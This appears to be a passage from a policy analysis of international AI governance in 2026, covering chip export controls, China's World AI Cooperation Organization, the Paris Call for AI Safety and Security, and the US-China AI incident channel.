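Chatham House argues that like-minded states should spread their digital infrastructure among themselves rather than each build everything alone. It also argues that they should design their controls together, because separate national regimes leave gaps between jurisdictions that evaders can use. On this view, allies most need a consistent position from Washington that they can plan around. The Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan are especially exposed to changes in American policy because their companies are deeply involved in making chips.

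### Shared testing and different rules

The clearest loss of cooperation so far involves the UK AI Security Institute. The June order interrupted the institute's testing, and US officials now want it to test new models after American agencies do. The institute still has access, so joint testing has weakened but not ended.

China was building its own testing capacity before these disputes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) describes how a Chinese network of AI safety organisations debuted at the Paris summit that February. Separate testers are useful if they compare methods, since one may find a danger that another missed, but if they don't accept each other's results, developers have to repeat the tests for each market.

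There is less evidence of incompatible rules. China's new organisation for AI cooperation intends to harmonise technical standards, and the signers of the Paris Call want common standards for evaluating frontier models. The two efforts could produce different standards, but neither has yet issued any that would force a country to choose.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Another eight joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The 37 members include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. Any state can join. A council makes decisions and a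 secretariat carries them out.

WAICO mainly offers help. Its priorities are to train people, widen access to AI, match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the United Nations. RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, also lists support for open-source software. At the conference that followed the signing, China offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). Divided evenly among 100 countries, that would be 50 places each, which would be useful but would not replace a shipment of chips.

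China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) refers to safe and fair development, but neither it nor SESEC mentions a duty to report incidents, submit models for testing or admit inspectors. WAICO therefore appears to offer benefits without requiring transparency. This raises the value of a developing country's outside option without adding any burden, but only by as much as the benefits are worth.

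American restrictions help explain why the organisation appeals to some governments. Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, warned at a UN Security Council meeting in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reads this as criticism of American chip controls or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

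Transparency conditions are unlikely to have caused WAICO. China's premier proposed it in July 2025, before the Gulf approvals and the H200 offer, and SESEC traces its principles to a Chinese initiative of 2023. The chip bans of 2022 and 2023 are a more plausible cause, along with China's wish to shape the rules. Members can still deal with Washington. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had joined by the end of July and still wanted American chips in November. All three then faced the new licence requirements, which gives them a further reason to use what WAICO offers. Thailand faces the same requirements, and if it joined next year, that would be better evidence that the licences were driving countries towards China.

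### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day after the signing, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six governments and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. According to both sources, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussions.

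The signers made broader promises to inform the public than any American chip buyer has been asked to make. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signers also committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but left the details open. They only recognised the value of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents and exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

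Access to chips or models does not depend on signing the declaration or keeping its promises. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. A developer can decide that outside testing is not "appropriate" and remain a signatory. The text does allow for "clear incentives" to encourage safety, so members could later attach benefits to it.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He had also attended the signing of the WAICO agreement, which suggests that the UN does not regard the Chinese organisation as an opponent.

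| | Who takes part | What they would disclose | Access attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 37 states, led by China | No known duty | Training and help in obtaining technology, open to any state that joins |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies, on the Dutch list | Model risks and non-sensitive test findings, mostly to the public | None |
| UN proposal | All countries, if they agree | Still to be settled, with independent oversight | None announced |

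None of the nine governments on the Dutch list belongs to WAICO, though neither arrangement forbids a country from joining both. WAICO offers benefits without requiring much disclosure, while the nine governments' arrangement involves disclosure but offers no benefits. A UN framework could connect the two, but if it required every country to disclose and offered nothing in return, poorer members might see it as the denial of technology that Pakistan warned about.

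### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

The 2026 talks between the United States and China are a useful test because each side had something the other wanted. China could have told the United States about dangerous incidents in return for looser chip controls.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to resume talks between governments | Absent from the discussion |
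| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Excluded from the preparatory talks |
| Shenzhen, November | Support for minimal guardrails, with no definition | Tightened three days earlier |

MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the silence about chips in May partly to Beijing feeling less urgency about American controls as it worked towards self-sufficiency. By September, Roytburg was listing looser controls among President Xi's main requests. Either Chinese priorities had changed, or officials had decided in May not to show how much they wanted the chips.

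On 20 September, four days before the Washington summit, Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

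Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the United States also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Rivals can share testing methods more safely than results, because a good test for biological risks helps both sides without revealing how capable either side's models are.

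On 19 November Trump said the leaders had agreed that guardrails, at least minimal ones, were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says more generally that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and doesn't mention chips or a military agreement.

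On the public record, the United States never exchanged chip access for disclosure, and Greer's statement shows that this was deliberate. Through the channel, each government instead shares information in return for the other's. A government that hides an incident risks losing the other's warnings but not its access to chips, and the other government may never find out. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Other countries and the public have not been promised a role in the channel.

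### Whether pressure helped or hindered the talks

American pressure may have brought China to the talks, since Xi wanted looser controls and could use the talks to ask for them. But the main controls had been in place for more than three years when the talks resumed, and that meeting did not cover chips. According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators said instead that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage in AI.

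The opposite reading is that the restrictions limited what the talks could achieve. The Cairo Review argued in 2025 that American policy had blocked an international safety regime and would keep doing so, since no regime could work without China's government and companies. The incident channel shows that controls don't prevent all cooperation, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened them. The argument is stronger for detailed commitments, because a Chinese official has good reason not to describe a laboratory's weaknesses to a government that is trying to slow it down. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

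The way governments are organised may partly explain the modest outcome. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. If that is right, looser chip controls alone wouldn't have produced a working alert system.

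The record fits the second reading somewhat better than the first, but mostly it shows two policies running side by side. Under either reading, a direct trade would also be difficult. China has ordered few of the H200s it is already allowed to buy, so offering more of them would secure little disclosure. Newer chips would be more attractive to Beijing, but they would also narrow the gap between the two countries, and the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues predicts the greatest loss of safety in close races. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and nothing announced so far links the two subjects.

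### Lowering the risk of division

A supplier can make separate arrangements less attractive, but most ways of doing so reduce its freedom to use access for other purposes.

The supplier could agree on criteria with its allies and publish them, so that any country meeting the same security and reporting standards would get the same terms. Malaysia would then know what it had to do to be treated like the UAE. The supplier could no longer use chips to reward investment or military help, and would have to refuse a favoured partner that failed the test, but recipients would no longer fear new demands. A fixed list of questions would also make the commitments less burdensome, which makes compliance easier to secure.

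Giving allies notice of a change would let them protect hospitals and other users that depend on the technology. Buyers could also use the time to stockpile. A data centre that normally takes 1,000 chips a month might respond to 60 days' notice by ordering 12,000, a full year's supply. If the supplier kept deliveries at the usual rate during the notice period, the data centre would get only 2,000. Notice works better for general rules than for emergencies. For an urgent suspension, the supplier could at least exempt allied government testers in advance, which would barely reduce its leverage because the testers are not the customers it wants to influence.

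Joint testing would give allies a reason to stay in a shared system, as long as they received the same early version of a model as the supplier's own testers. Joint findings would also be harder to ignore. If British and Japanese testers had examined the reported weakness in Fable and found it minor, the Commerce Department would have struggled to justify withdrawing the model from their countries. But the US government would lose its head start in learning what new models can do, and each additional tester would increase the risk of a leak.

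Stable terms can increase leverage as well as reduce it. In the example, a one-in-five yearly chance of losing access for unrelated reasons raised the required chance of detection and punishment to about 58%. If the supplier cut that risk to one in twenty, for instance by fixing the terms for five years, the required chance would fall to about 25%. But the supplier would then have to wait until the next review to ask about an unforeseen danger. An emergency clause would let it act sooner, but a clause as broad as the one in the Commerce Department's June letter would make the terms much less stable.

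The biggest concession would be to let recipients use other suppliers. Demands for exclusivity force a country to choose between suppliers, while demands for information don't, since a country can send customer lists to BIS and still sit on WAICO's council. Instead of exclusivity, the supplier could ask for reports on all of a country's large data centres, including those that run on Chinese chips, which BIS does not request today. The supplier would lose sales, and the recipient would have less to fear from a cut-off because it would have a better alternative. But a country that runs one Chinese data centre and reports on it discloses more than a country that turns down an offer requiring exclusivity.
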